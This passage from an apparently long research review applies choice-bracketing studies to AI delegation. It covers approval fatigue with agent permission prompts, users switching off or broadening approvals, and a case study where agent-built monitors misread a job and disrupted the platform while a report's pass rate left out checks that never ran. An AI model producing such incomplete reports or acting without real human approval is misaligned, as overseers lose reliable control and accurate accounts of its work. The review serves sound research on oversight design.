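*Choice bracketing and experience-based choice* (Hadar, Danziger and Morwitz, 2021) reports that in the original study, 50% of people who decided about all five bets together took the first one, compared with 32% of those who decided day by day. The original study took place in a classroom, where students expected to return for the later bets. Wong and Feldman think their own survey may have failed because participants knew they would decide only once.

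Another possible explanation is that the bets were all-or-nothing. Moher and Koehler (2010), in *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance*, separated two things that earlier experiments had changed at once: whether people see several choices together, and whether they later see the results added up. They gave 80 students 100 cents in each of 12 rounds and let them invest any amount of it. Each investment had a one-in-three chance of returning the stake plus a gain of 2.5 times the stake. Otherwise, the student lost the stake.

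Students who saw the rounds in groups of three invested more than those who saw them one at a time. These investments are unusually easy to combine. Each round has a one-in-three chance of winning, so a student can expect one win in three rounds, and that win more than covers the two losses if the student invests the same amount each time. Telling students their total earnings after every three rounds made no difference.

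The benefit of seeing rounds together disappeared when the chance of winning varied between 30% and 37%. When students saw these varied gambles in threes, reporting their total earnings made them invest less. In two further experiments, students chose between a gamble and a sure gain instead of deciding how much to invest. Seeing the choices together had no overall effect, even when every gamble was the same. Each experiment had fewer than 90 students divided among four groups and could have missed modest effects. Still, Wong and Feldman also had people accept or reject each of five bets, and their result fits this pattern.

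Moher and Koehler's totals may have had so little effect because of when students saw them. Moher and Koehler reported what three choices had earned after the students had made them, whereas Webb and Shu showed people what a whole series of plays was likely to earn before they decided. A student who learns that she made 50 cents over the last three rounds still has to work out what she is likely to make over the next three.

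Seeing options together can also change what people compare. Wong and Feldman asked participants what salary they would offer two programmers. One had completed 70 relevant projects but had mediocre grades, and the other had completed 10 and had excellent grades. When each person saw only one candidate, the average offer was about $10,500 higher for the one with better grades. When people saw both, the gap shrank to about $1,000. Someone who sees a single candidate probably can't tell whether 70 projects is a lot. Seeing both lets them compare the numbers, but doesn't require them to add anything up.

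Another of the studies shows how hard it can be to say which presentation is better. Participants scheduled four tasks over two Saturdays, with one reading task and one gardening task each day. Two tasks were tedious (reading a driver's manual and weeding) and two were pleasant (reading a favourite author's new novel and planting flowers). As expected, participants who scheduled everything at once were more likely to give each Saturday one pleasant task (42%) than those who scheduled the reading and the gardening separately (23%). But most of those who scheduled separately saved both pleasant tasks for the second Saturday, while nearly half of those who scheduled everything at once put both on the first.

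These answers don't show which group would have had the nicer fortnight. Wong and Feldman suggest that researchers ask people about their own goals and see which presentation brings them closer to those goals, instead of assuming that the wider view is better.

### One coupon for ten coffees

People may also take a wider view if a single decision covers many occasions. Hadar and colleagues describe an experiment by Redelmeier and Tversky in which rewording a question had this effect. The gamble offered an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. Most people preferred six plays to five. But when people heard that they had already played five times, without learning the results, most refused a sixth. Both questions were about adding one play to five, but only the first made people compare totals.

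Hadar and colleagues tested whether people can keep a wider view when they get feedback after every choice, as they do in everyday life. In their first experiment, students chose each day between two imaginary coffee shops and then learned that day's price at the shop they picked. One shop had frequent small discounts and the other had rare large ones.

After 20 days, half the students received ten coupons, each for 10% off one coffee at either shop. The rest received one coupon for 10% off their next ten coffees at one shop, which they had to name in advance. They could still buy coffee at the other shop at full price.

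| Which shop was cheaper on average | Students with ten coupons who chose it next | Students with one coupon who chose it next |
|---|---|---|
| The one with frequent small discounts | 50% | 70% |
| The one with rare large discounts | 44% | 58% |

The single coupon made its shop cheaper for the student who held it, so part of the difference may be students using their discount. But students first had to decide where to use the coupon, which was one decision about ten coffees. The percentages are rough because the analysis included only 84 students. Three more experiments, with groceries and routes to work, gave broadly similar results, and two of them also kept the feedback after each choice.

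A prompt like this makes people rely on their own estimate of the total, which can be wrong. In the experiment on routes, one road always took about 40 minutes, while the other usually took about 25 but sometimes took 75. Both averaged 40 minutes over the first 20 trips, yet participants later judged the variable road to be about four minutes faster. People who had to use a 20-day fast-lane pass on one road followed their estimates more closely than people with 20 single passes.

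Nobody lost much by this, because the roads were equally fast. But in the grocery experiment where prices most clearly favoured the shop with frequent discounts, that shop was $1 cheaper on average, and participants still judged the other one to be 35 cents cheaper. Encouraging people to think about the long run won't help them much if they have misjudged it.

### A monthly budget and a week of puddings

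A wider bracket leads to restraint in the examples of the smoker and the doughnut, but it can also lead people to spend more. Wong and Feldman asked participants to imagine being a poor student who has spent $50 on entertainment and would like to go to a $30 concert. Some had a budget of $50 a week and were on the last day of the week. Others had $200 a month or $2,400 a year and were on the seventh day of that period. With the weekly budget, 45% bought the ticket, compared with 76% with the monthly budget and 73% with the yearly one.

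The yearly and monthly budgets had no clearly different effects, whereas the yearly one might have had a larger effect if how far ahead people look were the important thing. The effect probably arose because the ticket exceeded the weekly budget but fitted within the monthly and yearly ones. Wong and Feldman see this study mainly as a demonstration of mental accounting and of goals as reference points.

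The last study was about desserts at a hotel, where the bread pudding was free, delicious and high in calories. People who ordered for all seven days on one page chose, on average, about half a pudding fewer than those who ordered for the weekdays first and then the weekend. The paper's text and table give slightly different averages, but the gap is about half a pudding in both. The effect is small (*d* = 0.29, a little under a third of the typical spread between people). Ordering each day on a separate page made no clear further difference.

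### What counts as bracketing

These studies may not all be about the same thing, so it is hard to say what they jointly show about bracketing. Wong and Feldman make this criticism themselves. Bracketing resembles framing and mental accounting, and it overlaps with goals as reference points and with the difference between judging options jointly and separately. Wong and Feldman and their reviewers often wondered whether bracketing was simply another name for that difference.

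The vagueness also makes the idea difficult to test. If the yearly budget had led to more ticket sales than the monthly one, researchers could have concluded that the effect grows as the bracket widens. Since it didn't, they can conclude that brackets are either broad or narrow, and that a month is already broad. Neither result counts against the theory unless researchers say beforehand where the boundary lies. Wong and Feldman call for clearer definitions that lead to falsifiable predictions, and suggest starting with systematic reviews of research on bracketing and related concepts.

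Ellis and Freeman's formal definition avoids much of this trouble because it compares choices with a known sum. But it only works when outcomes can be added together, which is true of the gambles but not of the programmers' salaries. It also isn't clear what sum a person planning two Saturdays should maximise.

This doesn't undermine the individual results, since adding up the gambles changed people's choices whatever we call it. But "broad bracketing works" is poor advice to a designer, who has to know whether to put choices on one page, calculate their combined effect, ask for one decision that covers many, or set a budget.

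### What an app could show the tenant

None of these experiments involved AI, so what follows is inference. Suppose an app told the tenant that she had asked her chatbot for help 214 times this month. Like Webb and Shu's picture of the dots, this would show how many times something happened but not what it led to. The number might startle her, but she would still have to work out whether asking that often was good or bad for her.

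Listing her requests on one page might not help much either. Handovers differ from one another, and people usually accept or refuse them outright. Moher and Koehler found little benefit from showing choices together under those conditions.

Showing people the combined consequences of their choices might do more, especially when they grant access, because software could work out those consequences from the permissions. For example, before someone gives her banking agent access to her email, the software could warn her that the agent will then be able to confirm large payments.

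Lost skill is much harder to display than saved time, because nobody yet knows how skill loss grows with the number of tasks delegated. If an app that writes letters shows its user only the time she saved, she will see a large gain but not how much worse she has become at writing them herself. She may then delegate more even if delegating is bad for her overall.

Even an accurate total could mislead someone if it covers only the past. In the invented example of the two hundred handovers, the person did best by stopping at 100, when she was about four hours ahead. If she checked her total only at 150, she would still be about three hours ahead and would probably conclude that delegating was going well. She would learn more from comparing where she would end up after 100, 150 and 200 handovers, which is closer to what Webb and Shu's participants saw.

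A good display could also lead people to delegate more when doing so benefits them. In an earlier example, a narrow bracketer refused ten handovers because no single one justified learning to use the system. If she saw that the ten together would leave her better off, she would presumably accept them, as people accepted more of the favourable gambles once they saw the chart.

Limits could have a similar effect without showing any consequences. Someone who allows herself five handovers a week and has used them up by Thursday has to break her rule to make a sixth. If she allowed herself twenty a month, she could make a sixth in the first week and still be well within the limit, and she might do so as readily as the students with a monthly budget bought their concert tickets.

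## Which measures work outside the laboratory and last

A chart of combined outcomes can change people's immediate choices. For the tenant, it matters more whether she still delegates differently three months later, when she has forgotten the chart and wants help with another letter. The few trials that followed people for weeks or months were about loans, investments and phones, so applying their results to AI is again an inference.

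### Three months of fees on an envelope

The best evidence comes from payday loans, small loans due on the borrower's next payday. In 2008 American lenders typically charged $15 to $17 for every $100 borrowed, and a borrower who couldn't repay could renew the loan by paying the fee again. Someone who borrowed $300 and renewed the loan every two weeks for three months would pay $270 in fees.

Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested whether showing people this sum would change how much they borrowed. Staff at 77 stores of a national chain handed over the cash in an envelope, and each store used a randomly chosen version of the envelope each day. One version listed the fees on a $300 loan, rising from $45 after two weeks to $270 after three months, next to the much lower cost of the same debt on a credit card. Borrowers received the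 envelope after taking out that day's loan, so it could affect only later loans.

The lender's records covered 1,441 borrowers for about four months afterwards. Those given an ordinary envelope borrowed in 54% of pay periods, while those who had seen the added-up fees borrowed in about 48%, or 11% less often. The gap grew from 3.5 percentage points in the first pay period to 6.4 in the second, perhaps because people needed time to save enough to stop borrowing.

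Many borrowers seem to have been thinking about one fee at a time. Bertrand and Morse later reached 185 of them by phone and asked what a $300 loan would cost over three months. About 40% didn't know, and most of those who answered gave the fee for a single pay period. However, the envelope showed the total fees and also compared them with a credit card's, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from showing the total. A savings planner for the refrigerator door, which suggested small expenses to cut, made no detectable difference.

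Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) points out that lenders' behaviour stayed fixed during the experiment. If a disclosure reduces lenders' business, they might raise their prices or find a way to obscure the disclosure. Texas provided a test in 2012, when it began requiring payday lenders to give customers a similar disclosure before every loan. *The effects of disclosure and enforcement on payday lending in Texas* (Wang and Burke, 2022) found a persistent 12% fall in the volume of lending over the first six months. An earlier version of the study found that lenders did not raise prices to compensate.

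This is close to the effect in the experiment, although Texans saw the disclosure before every loan and Bertrand and Morse's borrowers saw only one envelope. The two groups differ in other ways, but repeating the total doesn't seem to have added much.

Austin and Dallas went further by capping loans at 20% of a borrower's gross monthly income and requiring borrowers to pay off a quarter of the original loan at each renewal. Lending fell by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas, though Wang and Burke found no effect until the cities began enforcing the rules several months later. The limits reduced lending several times as much as the disclosure did. The larger reduction isn't necessarily better, because the limits also stopped people who might have looked at the total and still wanted the loan.

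The envelope showed the cost of a standard loan, whereas an app could show the tenant her own total. *An Experiment on Information Use in College Student Loan Decisions* (2020) describes a trial of something closer to the app. Half of about 10,000 students at an American university received letters showing how much they had borrowed so far and what they would have to repay each month. On average, the letters changed borrowing little, if at all. A student halfway through a degree still has to pay for the rest of it, so even if she dislikes her total, she may have few ways to reduce it.

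### Thirty years of floods

Some costs are small risks that build up. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, argued in 1978 that people neglect seat belts because they consider one trip at a time. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, an article from 1985, puts the chance of dying on any one trip at about one in 4 million. Over a lifetime of about 50,000 trips, it says, one person in 140 dies in a car accident and one in three suffers an injury that disables them for at least a day. (Multiplying the article's own figures gives a risk of death closer to one in 80.)

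People who considered the lifetime risk expressed more favourable views of seat belts than people who considered a single trip. Researchers later gave people brief messages about the risk of injury and followed up by telephone. But when they watched people arriving at and leaving meetings, the messages had made no observable difference to seat belt use.

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports more success with insurance. In one of its six online experiments, 2,076 people owned an imaginary house and decided, for each of 15 years, whether to insure it. Insurance cost 450 units of an invented currency, and a flood would do 45,000 units of damage. Some participants read that the chance of a flood was 1% a year. Others read that the chance of at least one flood in 30 years was 26%, which describes the same risk, because 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26.

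About 62% of those with the annual figure bought insurance in the first round, compared with 77% of those with the 30-year figure. Most of this difference lasted through all 15 rounds, even though participants learned after each one whether there had been a flood. But the rounds, which each represented a year, all took place in a single sitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through months of ordinary life.

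The effect was smaller among people from flood-prone counties, who were probably the most like real buyers. The 30-year figure raised their purchases by 5.7 percentage points, from 72%. This difference disappeared in the round immediately after a flood.

The length of the period hardly mattered. Telling people the five-year risk of 5% raised purchases by 14 points, and telling them the 200-year risk of about 87% raised purchases by 17, which was not clearly different. However, the combined risk may have to be large enough to notice. Chicago Booth's *How Can Discount Brands Stay Discounted?* gives the example of a 0.1% annual risk, which is only 1% over a decade and might not prompt anyone to act. This could also apply to the permissions that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing someone's medical records. A warning about ten of them might not bother her, but a warning about a hundred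 would show a risk of nearly 10%.

Chaudhry and colleagues also tried a premium almost three times the average loss. Fewer people bought insurance, but the 30-year figure increased purchases by about as much as at the fair price. A longer time frame may make people more cautious even when caution is expensive. An app that always showed the tenant her risks over 30 years and her time saved over one day would push her towards delegating too little.

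### Combined results for investors

Gneezy and Potters (1997), in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, had students bet repeatedly on a gamble that paid off on average. Students who set their bets for three rounds at a time and saw the combined result staked about two-thirds of their money, compared with about half for those who decided and saw results every round. If investors behaved the same way, they would take more risk when they checked their investments less often.

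Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?*, found that showing people aggregated returns did not increase their risk taking when they invested in real funds over a year. The laboratory result also did not hold when the gamble's possible returns changed, or when several days passed between the choice and its outcome. That delay matters for AI because the effects of delegating on someone's skills may take months to appear. A monthly report on the results of a person's delegation resembles the real-fund study more than the laboratory experiments.

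### One choice for nine occasions

A person can also choose a whole series at once, which psychologists call choice bundling. It should help people who are impatient in a particular way, giving up a lot to have something now instead of next year but much less to have it in nine years instead of ten. A standard formula for this pattern says that an amount *A* arriving after *D* days is worth

*A* / (1 + *kD*)

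today, where *k* measures impatience. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (2022) gives an example with *k* = 0.003. A person values $900 in a year at about $430 today, so she takes $450 now instead. Now suppose one choice settles three payments:

| Option | What it pays | What it is worth to her today |
|---|---|---|
| Sooner | $150 now, in one year and in two years | $269 |
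| Later | $300 in one, two and three years | $307 |

She now prefers the later payments, even though the terms haven't changed and each later payment is still twice as large as the sooner one and arrives a year after it. If she were offered only the first pair, she would still be tempted to take the money now. The second and third pairs are far enough away that she prefers the larger sum in each, and when she chooses for all three pairs at once, those preferences outweigh the temptation of the first.

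The study tested this with 302 smokers, whose choices each settled one, three or nine hypothetical gains or losses of money. Larger bundles made them give more weight to later outcomes, especially losses. This is mildly encouraging for the tenant, who saves ten minutes now and may lose some of her skill at writing later. She might give that loss more weight if she decided about her next nine letters together. But the smokers answered only one survey about hypothetical money, and the study didn't measure whether any of them smoked less.

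### Limits on a phone

Phone use is a closer parallel to chatbot use, because people use both many times a day and rarely consider the total. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, had about 2,000 Americans install an app that tracked their phone use. Some could also set daily limits, which they could change only for the next day onward. Over 12 weeks, these people spent about 16% less time on social media and similar apps than those who couldn't set limits.

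Zimmermann and Sobolev (2023), in *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction*, compared time limits with feedback in a trial with 112 people. People who committed to limits gradually reduced their phone use more than people who only monitored it. Turning the screen grey worked faster and had a larger effect, but it works by making the phone less appealing, not by changing how people bracket their choices.

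Limits may work better than feedback because people set them before they are tempted. The student who decided to write one paragraph a day without AI set this kind of limit. But a time limit on AI use could backfire. The developers who learned most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment took time to understand the chatbot's code, and someone with only 20 minutes of AI a day might skip that step. She would do better to limit the kinds of task she delegates.

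### Asking every time, or once for all

When an AI agent asks permission before each action, its users are likely to keep bracketing narrowly. With a standing rule, they can permit or forbid many actions at once.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends some "cognitive friction": agents should sometimes question an ambiguous request instead of carrying it out. But it also warns that when agents ask people for confirmation too often, people start approving without thought. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

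Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous permission requests in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers may have been less careful because none of their own work was at risk, but that doesn't easily explain why they became less careful after more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

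Frequent requests can therefore stop users from considering even each action on its own, and many respond by letting the agent act without asking. According to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users.

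*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by the Greek Courier, notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of this increase may come from users adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had, rather than from growing trust.

In June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking permission. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that allow nearly as much. A rule that allows every Python command, for example, lets the agent do almost anything, because a Python program can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

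Someone can make a very broad rule while thinking about only one case. The smokers in the bundling experiment saw the whole series before they chose, but a user who clicks "don't ask again" sees one command and has to imagine the others the rule would allow. If the button listed ten of them, she might choose a narrower rule.

Auto mode doesn't provide a broad view either, because it checks each action as it comes up, but it does count the actions it blocks. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can also add rules that forbid an action even if someone in their organisation later requests it. Like the phone limits, these rules let a person decide in advance what she won't allow when she is in a hurry.

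### What one operator kept for herself

A person can also settle in advance which decisions she will never delegate. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal software training who used AI agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, including its scheduling and payroll. She couldn't realistically check the code line by line, so she delegated the writing and much of the technical review. But she approved or revised each plan before work began, and no change went live until she had tried and approved it. She also decided which lessons went into the rulebook that the agents reread at the start of each session. The agents had no access to live data.

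Her rules allowed a great deal of work in bulk but required her approval for steps with lasting consequences. Like the student with her daily target, she thought broadly when she set the rules. She could then judge each change separately without approving hundreds of small actions.

Ferris and Bonilla drew on two interviews and six months of project records, which also show where the arrangement failed. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that the backup was usable. Another mistook a long-running job for a failed one and disrupted the platform by repeatedly trying to repair it. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result, which left out any check that never ran. An app that counted the minutes the tenant saved but not the skill she lost would have the same flaw.

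The operator's checks covered 69 of 84 items on outside lists of security concerns that she hadn't consulted while developing the checks. But this evidence comes from one person and one system, and she was closely involved in designing the arrangement being studied. Nobody built the same platform under different rules, so we can't tell whether her rules led to fewer faults.

### Ranking the measures

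The table starts with the measures that have the strongest evidence of changing what people do.

| Measure | Best evidence | Longest follow-up | Tried with AI users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing future costs added up | Randomised trial and a state law; borrowing fell by 11–12% | Six months | Not in these studies |
| Limits people set themselves | Randomised phone trials; use fell by about 16% in the larger one | 12 weeks | Not in these studies |
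| Describing a risk over many years | Randomised online experiments; insurance purchases rose by 6–17 points | One sitting | Not in these studies |
| One choice for a whole series | Randomised experiments with hypothetical money | One sitting | Standing permissions are common, but their effect on total delegation is untested |
| Keeping authority over consequential changes | One case study | Six months | Yes, by one operator |
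| Reporting combined results | Worked in the laboratory but not with realistic investments | One year | Not in these studies |

Self-set limits had a larger percentage effect than added-up costs, but they rank second because the evidence for added-up costs includes a law that applied to a whole state. The phone trials also included only people who had agreed to let an app track them.

Most of the measures with the best evidence were not tried with AI users in these studies. Anthropic's large experiment did involve an AI tool, but it measured whether people noticed a dangerous command, not whether they would delegate less after seeing the combined effect of their approvals.

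Even the best-supported measure might not change the tenant's habits much. If seeing the added-up costs reduced her chatbot use by the same proportion as it reduced payday borrowing, her 214 requests a month would fall to about 190.

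## Whether people would reject the running total

If the tenant's requests fell from 214 a month to 190, we still wouldn't know what she thought of making 214. She might have disliked the whole arrangement but managed to cut back only a little, or she might have been content and dropped a few requests that weren't worth the trouble.

Someone who sees her total could respond in three ways:

- She rejects it, because by her own standards it is more than she would have agreed to.
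- She endorses it, because she understands what she has gained and lost and would choose the same again.
- She delegates more, because AI turns out to be worth more to her than she had thought, just as people accepted more of the favourable gambles once they saw a chart of the totals.

Her behaviour alone can't show which of these has happened. A person who carries on as before may approve of her total, but she may also have skipped the summary, or feel stuck like the students who wished TikTok didn't exist but kept using it. She should count as endorsing the total only if she can say roughly what she has given up and turns down an easy way to get it back. To count as rejecting it, she should say that it is too much and then cut down, or support a limit on everyone if cutting down alone would put her at too great a disadvantage. Because AI use is growing anyway, showing that a display makes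 people delegate more requires a comparison with similar people who saw no display.

### Regretting a message and rejecting a year

Regret over one bad result is easy to mistake for rejection of the total. Suppose each handover has an independent 1% chance of going badly enough that the user regrets it. After 200 handovers, the chance of at least one regret is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Most heavy users would then have a bad experience to report, including people whose total had served them very well. A user might also reject the total without regretting any single handover. Every letter the chatbot wrote for the tenant might have worked, and she might still be dismayed to learn that she hadn't written one herself since January.

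Researchers could separate objections to the amount of delegation from objections to its failures by asking about a total in which every handover turned out well. If the tenant would still object to a year like that, she objects to how much she delegated. If she wouldn't, she mainly needs a better chatbot, or more care about when to use it.

The users who regretted messages that Claude had drafted objected to single results. Sharma and colleagues saw signs that a user had acted against her own values in 0.018% of conversations, about 270. That is probably an underestimate, since the researchers could detect regret only if the user came back and expressed it in the same conversation.

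Users' ratings depended on whether they had noticed a problem. In a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up much less often than average when there were signs that they had acted against their values. They gave one more often than average when they had acted on a false belief, and most of them seem to have gone on believing it. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that a user would endorse what she has delegated to the AI.

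One group in the same data comes closer to rejecting a running total. These users consulted Claude compulsively about medical, legal, family and work matters, and even about whether to shower or eat first. Some said they intended to act independently, which is an objection to the habit rather than to any one answer, but they kept returning. Many had nobody else to turn to or had given up on therapy and family, and some were in acute distress, so we may learn little from them about someone who asks for help with letters and dinner.

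### What people tell pollsters

Polls more often cover AI in general than what people themselves have handed over to it. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults for the Pew Research Center. They found that 61% said they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% a year earlier, and 17% were comfortable with the control they had.

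The question covered AI that other people use on the respondent as well as AI she chooses. In the same survey, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, so many were probably thinking of employers, banks and websites. Gleeson (2026), in *53% of US adults feel they have no say*, reports a Pew finding that 53% feel they have little or no control over AI in their healthcare. A patient can want a say in her hospital's software without rejecting any of the decisions she delegated to AI herself.

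People can also want both more control and more help. Kennedy and colleagues found that 73% would let AI assist with their daily tasks at least a little. That 73% and the 61% who wanted more control add up to 134%, so at least 34% must be in both groups.

Only 13% would accept "a lot" of assistance, while 60% would accept "a little". This is about the closest the survey gets to measuring whether people would approve a total in advance. Someone who answered "a little" in 2025 and now asks a chatbot seven things a day may have far exceeded what she had in mind, but we don't know how much she meant.

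The kind of task seems to matter a great deal. In the same survey, 74% said AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, but 73% said it should play none in advising people about their faith in God. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found similar distinctions among 3,488 adults. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims, and they largely wanted a human to review its work. If the tenant makes similar distinctions, she might not mind 200 requests for recipes and bus times but might object strongly to the three messages to her sister.

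Users' opinions of their own reliance are more directly relevant. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, surveyed 1,505 American adults in May 2026, including 1,163 users of chatbots and similar systems. Among the users, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves. These users were judging the amount of their reliance to be excessive by their own standards, which is close to rejecting a total.

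Yet the same users were far more likely to say that AI had improved their critical thinking (42%) than that it had worsened it (8%), and the same was true of decision-making (39% and 6%). At least 31% of users must therefore feel overly dependent without thinking that their critical thinking has got worse. They may dislike dependence in itself, or they may feel a mild unease that they would never act on. It is easy to agree that you rely on something too much, and agreeing doesn't commit you to cutting down.

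People are more pessimistic about others than about themselves. Rainie and Anderson found that 55% of adults were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically, and 15% were confident. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 40% expected AI to affect society negatively and 16% positively, while 31% expected it to affect their own lives negatively and 23% positively. Many people might therefore reject the running total for society while accepting their own.

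Good Faith Media also reports that the share of adults who have used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49%. These figures don't show whether people are increasingly doing something they think is bad for them, because the people who expect harm may not be the people who use chatbots.

### Following a wrong answer

To properly endorse a running total, a person has to know how well it has served her, and people who consult AI may overestimate how well it has. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, introduce the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person deliberately gives a tool a particular job, such as long division.

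In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, 359 people answered seven questions that each invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. One group had no AI, and the other could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others.

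| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% probably overstates how often people surrendered. People without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong, so some of those counted as following a wrong answer may have reached it on their own. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. This chatbot was also wrong about half the time on simple puzzles, far worse than the assistants people use at home, so a habit of trust that works well at home could have misled people in the study.

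Their confidence is more worrying for anyone who wants to ask people about their totals. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, 12 points higher than those without it. But they answered only about 51% of questions correctly, averaging the two chatbot rows in the table, which is about 5 points more than people working alone. Someone who is overconfident in this way all year could endorse a total that has helped her less than she believes.

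In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers. Because payment and feedback changed what people did, at least part of their uncritical following was not a settled preference. Shaw and Nave combined the two, so we can't tell which mattered more.

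Those participants became more selective about which answers to accept. If the tenant changed in the same way, she might still make 214 requests a month but use the replies much more carefully, and a researcher who counted only her requests would miss the change.

### What experts fear

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, one of which is the loss of human agency. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts expected the most severe harm over five years to come from dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information.

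Loss of agency is not among those five. However, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even if organisations and governments take practical steps to reduce the risk. Catastrophic harm here means, for example, more than a million deaths or damage to civilisation on a similar scale. They judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and developers and governments to be the most responsible for acting.

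The experts estimated harm, not what users would accept. Most users might be happy with a loss of agency that alarms specialists, and the tenant might hate a degree of reliance that no specialist would call a risk. The experts' ratings are a reason to ask people what they think of their totals, but they can't replace people's answers.

### Why her answer might mislead

Even a person who studies her total carefully may misjudge the gains. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. The programmers believed that AI was speeding them up, as Bowley (2026) recounts in *METR's developer productivity research*. METR (2025) considered people's poor estimates a more robust finding than the slowdown, which it suspected might not hold for later models.

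Its caution was justified. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time returning developers took by 18%, with a plausible range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefited most tended to drop out of the experiment. Newer systems probably save programmers even more time, but that doesn't make people better at estimating how much.

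According to Bowley, the follow-up broke down because it required developers to work without AI, and they had become too reliant on it to do so. In a sense they endorsed their running total, since they gave up a place in the study to keep using AI. But someone might refuse to work without AI because it serves her well or because she has lost the skill to work alone, and the refusal looks the same in either case.

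In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had added to the value of their work, possibly because they remembered the earlier trial. If an app asked the tenant how much time she had saved and then showed her the answer as part of her total, she would be endorsing her own guess.

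Reliance can also change what people want, so the tenant might approve in December of a total she would have refused in January. She could have learned something in between, for instance that her landlord answers the chatbot's letters and ignored hers. Or she could be so out of practice that she now finds writing letters unpleasant. To tell these apart, it might help to ask whether she would write her own letters again if her old ability came back overnight. If she would, her approval in December depends on her having lost the skill. Her answer would still be a guess, so it would be better to let her practise for a few weeks and then ask.

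The standards a person held in January aren't necessarily right either. Someone who has barely used AI may set a strict limit because the technology is unfamiliar, and may later have good reasons to relax it.

Finally, her reaction will depend on the unit used for the total. The same month could appear on her screen as 214 requests, seven a day, or every letter she sent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to think about the choice. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that someone can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. If the tenant decides whom to write to and what she wants from them, and the chatbot does the rest, she has handed over nearly all of the wording but none of the aims. She might reject the description "AI wrote 95% of your letters" and endorse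 "you decided what every letter was for", though both would be true.

Sharma and colleagues similarly don't count every lost skill as disempowering. A sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars but has GPS can still go where she wants. A display that gives each lost skill equal weight would make her total look worse than she thinks it is.

### A study that could settle it

None of these surveys and experiments showed people the total of the decisions they had delegated to AI and then asked whether they accepted it. Such a study could start with people who have only recently begun to use an AI assistant, before reliance has had much time to change their standards.

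Each participant would first record a target in her own words and in several units: the decisions she wants to keep, how well she wants to be able to write or calculate unaided, and which accounts AI may reach. She would also write down what would change her mind. If the tenant wrote "I'd let it handle my landlord if he starts replying", and he later started replying, a higher total in June would not show that her standards had slipped.

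The researchers would then assign participants at random to one of three groups for six months.

| Group | What participants see each month |
|---|---|
| Separate requests | Only the usual chat window |
| Task count | The number of tasks they have handed over |
| Combined consequences | Time saved, changes in unaided test scores, what AI could do with all the access they have granted, and where the same pace would leave them in a year |

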